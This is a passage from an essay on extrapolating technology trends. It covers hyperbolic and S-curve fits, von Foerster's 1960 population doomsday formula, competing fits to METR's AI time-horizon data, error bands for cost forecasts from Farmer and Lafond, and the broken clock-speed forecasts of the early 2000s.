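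Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord's example is the rule dx/dt = x log x, which produces a double exponential, the type of curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing. Evidence that a trend is accelerating therefore doesn't imply that it will become infinite on some date. Ord is writing about AI systems that improve their successors, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He defends hyperbolas as models that may accurately describe part of a process before they fail. This defence doesn't cover a forecast of an event at T, because the curve becomes infinite there and must be wrong.

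### What early data reveal about a ceiling

Under logistic growth, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the exponential rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate, and at the inflection point it grows at half. The logistic curve stays within 1% of the exponential it started on until the quantity passes 1% of the ceiling.

Few technology records are accurate enough to show a 1% difference in growth rate. Suppose a quantity on a logistic curve now stands at 1 unit. If its ceiling is 100 units, it is growing at 99% of the exponential rate, and if its ceiling is 10,000 units, it is growing at 99.99%. A forecaster whose measurements are off by several per cent can't tell these cases apart, although the final levels differ by a factor of 100. Even at the inflection point, the exponential is only twice as high as the logistic curve, so the real quantity is just one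 doubling behind the exponential.

Forecasters who expect an S-curve therefore have to get the ceiling from somewhere else, and they often set it too low. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares the solar power projections in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. Year after year, the agency projected that new installations would level off at about their latest value, but they kept growing. The agency's main scenarios assume that governments will do roughly what they have already announced, so they aren't pure forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts underestimated solar growth every time. Solar power does have a ceiling, since people need only so much electricity, but that was no reason to expect installations to level off at the current year's value, and falling panel prices kept bringing in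 new buyers.

S-curves fitted by computer have a related weakness. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, tested them on 148 research fields, using the monthly number of new papers in a large online archive as a stand-in for technological development. For each field they fitted an S-curve to the first third of the record and forecast the next three years, then did the same with the first two-thirds. For comparison they used ARIMA, a standard statistical model that in this case predicted each month from the previous month's value and error. It assumes neither a growth spurt nor a ceiling.

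The median errors were nearly equal, at 36.3% for the S-curves and 38.2% for ARIMA. The mean error was 985% for the S-curves and 50% for ARIMA, because a few S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. An S-curve has to contain a growth spurt, so where a field hadn't had one yet, the fitting procedure put it just after the last data point, where it didn't worsen the fit.

The accuracy of the S-curves depended heavily on how far a field had developed. In a smaller group of fields, S-curves fitted to the first third of the record had a mean error of 5,876%, against 60% for ARIMA. With two-thirds of the record, the S-curves did better than ARIMA, at 35% against 50%. So an S-curve can be useful once much of the rise has happened, though by then there is less left to forecast. These results are for counts of papers, and S-curves might do better or worse on costs or speeds.

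### Computing grew faster than an exponential

Over the long run, computing has risen above the exponential, whereas a logistic curve falls below it. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the machines of 2006. It found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

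The cost of computing fell very unevenly. Before the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, although the data don't clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones. From 1945 to 1980, cost halved about every 22 months, and after 1980 it halved about every 13 months. Progress slowed in the 1970s for reasons he couldn't identify.

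One forecaster could read this record as a single curve that keeps steepening, and another as several straight lines with breaks between them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both readings in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six records, which measured the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without its cost. Five went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, doubling times had shrunk enough to reject a plain exponential at statistically significant levels.

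They then compared the exponential with three other curves: a hyperbola, a double exponential like Kurzweil's, and two exponentials joined at a break. Within the period of the data, the curves ran close together. Extended by a few decades, they "diverge wildly". Nagy and colleagues scored them with a relative of Akaike's measure,

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

where n is the number of data points. BIC penalises extra constants more heavily than AIC does once there are more than seven points. The joined exponentials beat the hyperbola on five of the six records, and the double exponential lost to the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to rank the curves reliably, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were too uncertain to mean anything.

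Nagy and colleagues nevertheless expected the joined exponentials to forecast badly. If a model allows one unexplained break in the past, there is no reason to rule out another in the future. They also passed on a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people can tell any story they like by choosing where the segments begin and end.

Later data have fallen below all the accelerating curves, at least for computing per dollar. Kurzweil's 2024 chart shows an 11,200-fold gain in the 18 years after 2005. If the pace that Nordhaus found after 1980 had continued, the gain would have been about 100,000-fold. The comparison is rough because Kurzweil and Nordhaus chose different machines, but it suggests that even extending the post-1980 growth rate unchanged would have overestimated the gain. A forecaster who correctly rejected a constant exponential in favor of an accelerating curve, based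 on a century of evidence, would therefore have made a worse forecast.

### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is of world population. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist at the University of Illinois, made it with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. *Doomsday*, their 1960 paper in *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

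They began with fruit flies in milk bottles, which follow a logistic curve because more flies means more competition for the same food. People, they argued, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting its members from nature. In that case the percentage growth rate would rise with the number of people. Fitting this idea to the 24 estimates gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

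where N is the world's population in year t. The exponent is almost 1, so this is nearly the simple hyperbola in the table above. The formula typically missed the estimates by only about 7%. It reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. The exact day was partly a joke, since the paper gives the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates for the middle of each year.

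| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.6 times too high |

For the middle of 2026, the formula gives about 480 billion people.

The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 the management scholar Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was ahead of the formula as late as the halfway point. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the population's fall behind the formula to about 1993. This is consistent with the formula's figure of 5.6 billion people for that year, which is close to the UN figure.

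Growth rates would have revealed the problem sooner. The formula requires yearly growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1.3% by 2000. It fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, nearly twenty years before the total population fell below the formula's prediction. Because the population had been above the forecast, someone who checked only the totals would have kept thinking the forecast was right.

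The paper's evidence for its precision was weaker than it looked. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures assume that population followed a hyperbola and show only how closely each ruler could have located its end. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the equation, reports that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

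The paper also points out that its forecast extends a record of two millennia by only 68 years, or 4%. But the formula has the population doubling infinitely many times in those 68 years, compared with about four times in the whole record before them. The length of a record in years is a poor guide to how far a forecaster can safely extend it when the quantity is about to change much more than it ever has. The formula also fails when extended backward. Von Foerster and colleagues noted cheerfully that it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

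The formula did not account for parents choosing smaller families. The paper proposed that growing knowledge and cooperation made population growth accelerate. These had lowered death rates, but they later brought contraception, longer schooling and better odds that a child would survive. In most countries people responded by having fewer children, which helped end the acceleration.

Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for a fall in births. Their subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and Popper said every forecast from a trend needs such a condition. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population steady, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its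 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. According to IBTimes UK, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate. Population is still rising, partly because people live longer and partly because earlier growth left so many people of childbearing age.

The paper's prediction was wrong, even though its curve fitted two thousand years of data and then more than thirty years of new data. The paper was reasonable as a warning, and the world roughly did what it recommended, though mostly without the central control it described.

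### The shape of METR's curve

The METR time horizon has a much shorter record, which starts in 2019. METR gave AI models 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. Short tasks take seconds and long ones take many hours. For each model, METR then fits the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z).

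Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person takes to do it, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. METR plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and found that a straight line fitted very well, which means that h grew exponentially.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve instead, using the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their University of Pennsylvania preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, started the argument about a plateau. METR had reported that an S-curve would have its inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

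The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but it follows from the equation, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured a horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and a little under two hours for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

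METR had already measured a longer horizon before the preprint came out. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works at METR, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in mid-January, at about five hours. That model wasn't among the 15. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

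Part of the gap comes from a change in the measure. METR revised its task set in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon, for example, from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion would put it at a little over five hours. Opus 4.5 would then be close to the ceiling, but the central estimate for Opus 4.6 would still be more than twice the ceiling.

The curve levelled off so early largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured its errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR worked with logarithms. A curve that is off by half misses by one minute for a model with a two-minute horizon, and by an hour for a model with a two-hour horizon. Squaring the errors makes the second count 3,600 times as much as the first. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last year or so of models, whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight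 line. With logarithms, both errors count equally, which seems better here because METR's uncertainty about a horizon grows with the horizon. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves. One represents a language model's basic ability, and the other represents "reasoning", meaning special training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. They prove that a product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them reaches its inflection point, and then levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026.

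This resembles Kurzweil's succession of technologies, but he expects another S-curve to follow each time, while Ge and colleagues say that predicting whether one will requires knowledge of the field. Their two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the plateau it predicts couldn't have shown up in February. But both curves turned out too low. Continuing the seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours and 42 minutes gives about three and a half hours for February and less than six hours for July.

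Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were less careful in their abstract, where they wrote that the data don't support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons". The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, has an even firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

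Alexander replies that a trend needn't level off just when someone analyses it. This is a good answer to the single logistic curve, whose ceiling was justified only by the curve's fit, but a weaker one to the two-part model, which includes a cause for the recent growth and a reason that cause might run out.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, fitted eight curves to the early data on each measure and predicted the later data, then refitted them after adding each new data point. The main test was the average error over the next six months. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. The best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another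 to the rest, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning models changed the trend, but they disagree about which curve to extend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models continues upward, while the reasoning S-curve in Ge and colleagues' two-part model levels off. Epoch AI's test can't settle this, because none of its eight curves levels off. Several of the accelerating curves also forecast about equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. All three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

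A personal forecast from the same period shows how quickly a choice of curve can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster writing on Planned Obsolescence predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. She started from five hours and assumed a little less than two doublings, which gave somewhat under 20 hours. She then raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. One month later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours.

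That is a large revision to base on one very uncertain data point. Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means a doubling time of about two months, but the ends of the confidence interval, 5.3 and 66 hours, would mean either almost no progress or nearly four doublings. She also had evidence from METR's longest tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, each at least some of the time. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can no longer measure how much further its abilities extend.

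In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours". The exponential, the accelerating curves and the two-part model differ most at horizons longer than that, so METR needs harder tasks before its data can be used to choose between them.

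Longer tasks may create a new problem with the unit. Planned Obsolescence points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project lasting many months usually consists of smaller jobs. If AI models can do each of the smaller jobs and keep track of the whole, then a model that handles 80-hour tasks might also handle projects that would take years for one person to finish. The time-horizon curve would then look hyperbolic even if the models were improving no faster than before.

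## How large the errors of extended cost trends have been

METR's record covers about seven years, which is too short to measure how far a forecast drifts in ten or twenty. Cost records are more useful for this because companies and government agencies have recorded the prices of chemicals, metals, electronic parts and power sources for decades. Researchers have used these records for hindcasts, which test the third premise, that the forecaster knows the likely error at a given lead time and can tolerate it.

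### Forecasting from the calendar or from production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for how costs fall, using 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls with total production, as Wright had found for aircraft. The other four formulas used production with a year's delay, used annual production as a measure of economies of scale, or combined two quantities.

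In the hindcasts, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap appeared mainly at long lead times and was of borderline statistical significance. A formula by Nordhaus that combined time with total production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that it was dropped. Forster and Sober described this danger of extra constants. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

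The near tie is surprising because the two laws have different practical implications. A government that wants cheaper solar panels can bring the cost down by buying them if cost depends on production, but can only wait if cost depends only on time. Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 that the laws are hard to tell apart because each implies the other when production grows exponentially. Suppose cost is proportional to e^(−at) and total production Q is proportional to e^(rt). Eliminating t makes cost proportional to Q^(−a/r), which is Wright's law with the exponent b = a/r.

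Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured all three numbers separately for 51 technologies. For transistors, a is 0.498 and r is 0.582, which implies an exponent of 0.86, and fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.85. For solar panels, both methods give 0.38, which means that cost fell 23% with each doubling of production. The fall per doubling ranged from about 5% for wind turbines to 86% for cars. It was largest for products such as cars and milk, whose total production took decades to double. Lafond and colleagues think the traditional figure of 20% became popular because of a biased choice of early examples.

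Yearly production is often erratic, but total production to date grows more smoothly because it is a running sum. For aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for production and 4 points for total production to date. Telling the two laws apart requires technologies whose total production grows at widely varying rates, and the records contain few of them.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison and again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than extrapolating costs over time. This was despite giving Wright's law the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They mention one earlier test, from 2008, in which Wright's law was much more accurate. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, they recommend extrapolating over time, which is simpler and almost as accurate.

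### Why errors build up

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, focused on Moore's law and worked out in advance how large its errors should be. They started with 66 cost series and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, leaving 53. For each year with enough earlier data, they measured the average rate of decline over the previous five years, extended it from that year's cost, and compared the result with every later cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They used a very short window of five years to leave as many years as possible for testing.

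Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

The drift μ is the technology's average yearly change, and n is a random shock that averages zero. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. When these numbers are small, they can be read as approximate percentages, so a drift of −0.02 means that cost falls by about 2% a year.

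Fixed trend lines and random walks lead to different forecasts after a price shock. Suppose a shortage raises the price of a part by 20%. A forecaster using a fixed line expects the price to drop back to the line. With a random walk, next year's fall starts from the higher price, so the 20% remains until other shocks cancel it. Nagy and colleagues used fixed lines, and because the cost of solar power had recently risen above its line, their solar forecast began with a sudden drop in the first year. Solar prices did fall steeply soon afterwards, but across all the technologies, Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors on average by starting from the latest cost, especially at short lead times.

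The likely size of the error follows from the model. Let t be the lead time and m the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster averaged to estimate the drift.

- **Future shocks.** The variance, or squared standard deviation, of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances. After t years it is tK².
- **The estimated drift.** An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives t²K²/m.

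Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two variances add. The square root of their sum is the standard deviation of the error in log cost:

s = K · √(t + t²/m).

Future shocks contribute more to the error than the mistake in the drift does when the lead time, t, is shorter than the record of m yearly changes. Beyond that, the mistake in the drift contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to t. A longer record therefore helps most with distant forecasts. At 20 years, s is 10K for a forecaster with five yearly changes and about 5.6K for one with 37. More data can't bring it below 4.5K, because the next 20 years of shocks can't be predicted from past data.

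K also has to be estimated from the data, which makes large errors somewhat more likely than under a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails.

### How the formula did

The actual errors grew with lead time over the full 20 years, as the formula predicts, but the average squared error at any given lead time was about twice what the formula implied.

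Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year for a technology to be followed by another. Shocks in the same direction add up faster than independent ones. They added a constant, θ, for the share of each year's random shock that carries over into the next. With θ set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every lead time.

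Farmer and Lafond picked θ = 0.63 to produce this match, so the agreement in overall size proves little. It is more impressive that one value worked for 20 lead times at once and also gave roughly the right mix of small and large errors. Estimating θ from the cost records gave about 0.25, which the spread of errors ruled out. They suspect that θ varies between technologies and say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Another possibility is that drifts change occasionally, which would enlarge the forecast errors without making neighbouring years look very similar.

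Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 years to 16, which suggests that old data stayed relevant. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were about as likely to be too high as too low, but beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

### Two forecasts 20 years ahead

Two technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data illustrate the size of these errors. For transistors, the drift is −0.50, K is 0.24 and m is 37. The median forecast is that log cost falls by 20 × 0.50 = 10, which divides the cost by about 22,000. The square root of 20 + 400/37 is 5.55, so s is 5.55 × 0.24 = 1.33. A 95% band extends about two standard deviations each way, or 2.70 in log cost. Since e^2.70 is about 15, the band runs from about one-fifteenth of the median forecast to 15 times the median forecast.

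Transistors get cheaper so quickly that an error of 2.70 equals only 5.4 years of progress. A forecaster who predicted when transistors would reach a certain cost would probably have been right to within about five years.

Aluminium has a drift of −0.02, K of 0.08 and m of 39, so the standard deviation s is 0.44. The 95% band is much tighter in money, at only 2.4-fold either way. The median forecast is that the cost falls by a third in 20 years, or 0.40 in log cost. That is less than one standard deviation, so there is about an 18% chance that aluminium will cost more after 20 years than at the start. The width of the band is equivalent to 45 years of progress, so a prediction of when aluminium will reach a given price would be worth very little.

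| 20-year forecast | Transistors | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Median final cost, relative to the start | 1/22,000 | 67% |
| 95% band around the median | 15-fold either way | 2.4-fold either way |
| The same band in years of progress | 5.4 either way | 45 either way |
| Chance of costing more than at the start | Practically zero | 18% |
| 95% band with autocorrelation (θ = 0.63) | 39-fold either way | 3.4-fold either way |

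Allowing for autocorrelation widens both forecasts. The band for transistors grows from five years either way to about seven, and the chance that aluminium will cost more rises from 18% to 25%. Using Lafond and colleagues' less rounded drift of −0.022 lowers the 18% to 16%.

Across all 53 technologies, volatility (K) rises with the speed of improvement. The best-fitting line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost). Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, though they suggest that fast-improving technologies may be riskier investments. Because the line starts above zero, K is larger relative to the yearly fall for slow technologies than for fast ones. Forecasts for fast technologies therefore have larger errors in cost but smaller errors in the date a given cost is reached.

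This supports Kurzweil's claim that large errors in his targets would change his dates only slightly, at least for quantities that improve as fast as transistors. His 2001 formula was about 80 times too high after 22 years, a larger error than the usual noise around a steady exponential would explain. In the hindcasts, the error band for transistors at that lead time is about 50-fold, with autocorrelation included. The comparison is loose because he forecast a different quantity and used an accelerating curve.

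### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar module prices, up to 2030. A module is the finished panel of cells, without its installation or wiring. In 2013 dollars, modules cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used a drift of −0.10, K of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and θ of 0.63. Their median for 2030 works out at 15 cents per watt, and they put the probability that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

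For 2024, the same settings give a median of 27 cents and a 95% band from about 6 cents to $1.30. Late that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling standard modules in bulk for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars. That price was inside the band, which is easy with a band this wide, but it was close to the lower edge. The median forecast doesn't reach 8 cents until about 2036. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the lower edge would have been 8 or 9 cents, and the actual price would have been on it or just below. The bulk prices probably exaggerate the progress, since many of the manufacturers were losing money and the 2013 figure was an average for the whole market.

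The forecast did get the direction and rough scale right, and anyone who had budgeted for solar power using the median would have paid less than expected. Another forecast in the same paper was too optimistic. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar production and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that they had no good error estimates for this forecast and that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only a fraction of all energy use. For contrast, they quoted an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency that had solar supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks too low.

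A forecaster who uses Wright's law to predict a date has to predict production first. Lafond and colleagues forecast solar costs with both laws and got nearly identical median forecasts, but only because they assumed that total production would keep growing at its past rate of about 38% a year. Most experts they cite expected solar to spread more slowly as grids had trouble storing its power.

Farmer and Lafond compare the solar forecast, with its error band, to a forecast for a hypothetical technology that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. Solar's median price falls to a third after ln 3 / 0.10 = 11 years, so the two median forecasts cross in 2024. Solar then has only a 50% chance of being the cheaper of the two. Likewise, an event has only about an even chance of having happened by a single date read off a trend line.

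### Formulas against experts

The usual alternative to extending a curve is to ask experts on the technology. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past expert forecasts found many to be inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside the stated range too often. Farmer and Lafond add that experts may copy each other or have a financial interest in the answer, and that the likely size of their errors is hard to calculate in advance.

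Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts and formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they took probability ranges that experts had given in the past, produced forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws as of various past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges were better at capturing the actual costs, and their median forecasts were closer. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the formulas', though the experts had less reason to be confident.

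However, every method, whether based on trends or experts, underestimated how fast costs would fall in almost every technology, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts erred slightly the other way. The contrast most likely comes from the choice of technologies. The six energy technologies were all studied in one period of heavy investment and government support, so they don't provide six independent tests. A general rule drawn from them, such as "trends are always too cautious", would be wrong for most of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data set for people who model energy systems, cites recent findings that many of the cost projections in use are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

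Formulas also need data, which new technologies lack. The research centre CMCC's news release about the comparison, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, says that experts are often the only source of information about an emerging technology. One remedy is to ask them easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how researchers led by Sievert asked experts in 2024 how complex a technology's components were and how much each one had to be customised, then looked up how fast the costs of technologies of that type had fallen. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

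The forecaster must also decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water and make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that all manufacturers learn from every unit sold anywhere, or that each region or design learns mostly from its own units. Both assumptions are defensible, but they lead to materially different cost forecasts even at the same rate of learning. Hindcasts of long-established products are of little help in choosing between them.

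In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the formulas to a much larger decision, comparing three scenarios for the world's energy system. They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers using methods tested on more than 50 technologies. They found that a rapid switch to green energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change.

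The forecasts in each scenario depend on how much of each technology the world installs. The conclusion therefore relies on Wright's law being causal, so that installing more panels makes them cheaper. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between production and cost as well established, but not the causal link, because some of the correlation may arise from low prices leading people to buy more. Hindcasts can't settle this, since forecasts based on the correlation would be accurate in either case as long as production and cost kept moving together. The direction of causation would matter once a government deliberately changed production, which is the case Way and colleagues consider.

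### What the records leave out

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies is the easiest part of their test to criticise. They used the complete records to identify and remove the 13 series that hadn't improved, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of the period couldn't have known which technologies those would be. The errors kept the same pattern when they repeatedly dropped a random half of the technologies, but they drew every half from the 53 that had improved, so this check doesn't show how removing the other 13 affected the errors.

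Removing the technologies that didn't improve could have only a small effect on the size of the errors. Refined sugar, one of the series Farmer and Lafond removed, was among the easiest to forecast for Nagy and colleagues, who didn't require a technology to improve. The removal has a greater effect on what a reader expects from a technology picked at random, because it makes falling costs look more common than they are. Farmer and Lafond had also started from the records they could find, mostly in published studies. People seldom spend decades recording the price of a product that failed, so this earlier selection biases the reader's expectation in the same direction, by an amount that is harder to measure.

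Changing quality is a second problem. A television from the end of the record is much better than one from the beginning, but the price per set doesn't reflect the improvement. Farmer and Lafond think that consistent units would make forecasts more accurate, so the errors they found would be an upper limit on what a careful forecaster should expect. They may be right for televisions. For some products, though, adjusting for quality means deciding how much an improvement is worth, and a forecaster could choose an adjustment that makes the trend smoother.

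Most of the series are short, which leaves few tests at long lead times. Of the 53 series, 39 cover 20 years or less. Only nine are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead with a five-year window, and they allow 121 such forecasts in total, 54 of them for American milk. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no important difference. Extending the test to 73 years ahead also barely changed the results, but milk is the only technology that can be tested beyond 34 years.

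Kurzweil published the 2045 date in 2005, a lead time of 40 years. For that lead time, the formula with the transistor figures gives a 95% band of about 9 years either way, or 12 with autocorrelation. That would be a respectable margin for a cost forecast made so far ahead, but only the milk record in the data is long enough to test it.

The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Farmer is an author of four of the studies described here, and Way worked on two of them. The tests by Nagy, Farmer and Lafond all draw mainly on cost records from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and lists research still to do. Outside the group, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative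 Technology Forecasting*, searched the literature since 1990 and narrowed 5,498 results to 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation. They say that no method is generally accepted as the best, partly because the choice depends on the available data and the forecast's purpose.

All these bands assume a steady drift, but real trends sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond say that their records contain several clear structural breaks, each of which has already enlarged the measured errors on which the bands are based. They think breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". This is a good answer to the objection that a possible break makes forecasting pointless.

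An average band works only if future breaks are as large and as frequent as those in the records. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series, and much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The price of oil, the raw material for many of those chemicals, roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, too late to affect the measured errors. The band also treats the risk of a break as the same for every technology with the same volatility. A product that depends on a single fuel, or whose makers are close to a physical limit, needs a wider band than the formula gives.

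## Technology trends that broke

Unlike an average error band, an individual case can show why a trend broke and whether anyone could have known beforehand, if the forecast, the data behind it and the outcome are all on record.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior engineer at Intel, reported in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the clock speed of Intel's leading processors had risen 50-fold in a decade, about 13-fold from better manufacturing and fourfold from better design. He predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations per second.

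This forecast was more cautious than a plain extrapolation. Intel's fastest processor ran at 1.5 GHz in early 2001, so doubling every two years would have taken it past 30 GHz by 2010. Gelsinger also had a reason to be bold, because an earlier forecast of his had been about six times too low. In 1989 he and his colleagues had extended 20 years of data and predicted a clock speed of over 250 MHz for 2000.

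Other forecasts from the period were similar. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of over 11 GHz in 2010 and almost 29 GHz in 2016. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* summarized Intel's plans under the heading "10GHz by 2005". SBN's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors* reported that Intel expected to ship 10 to 20 GHz processors by the end of the decade.

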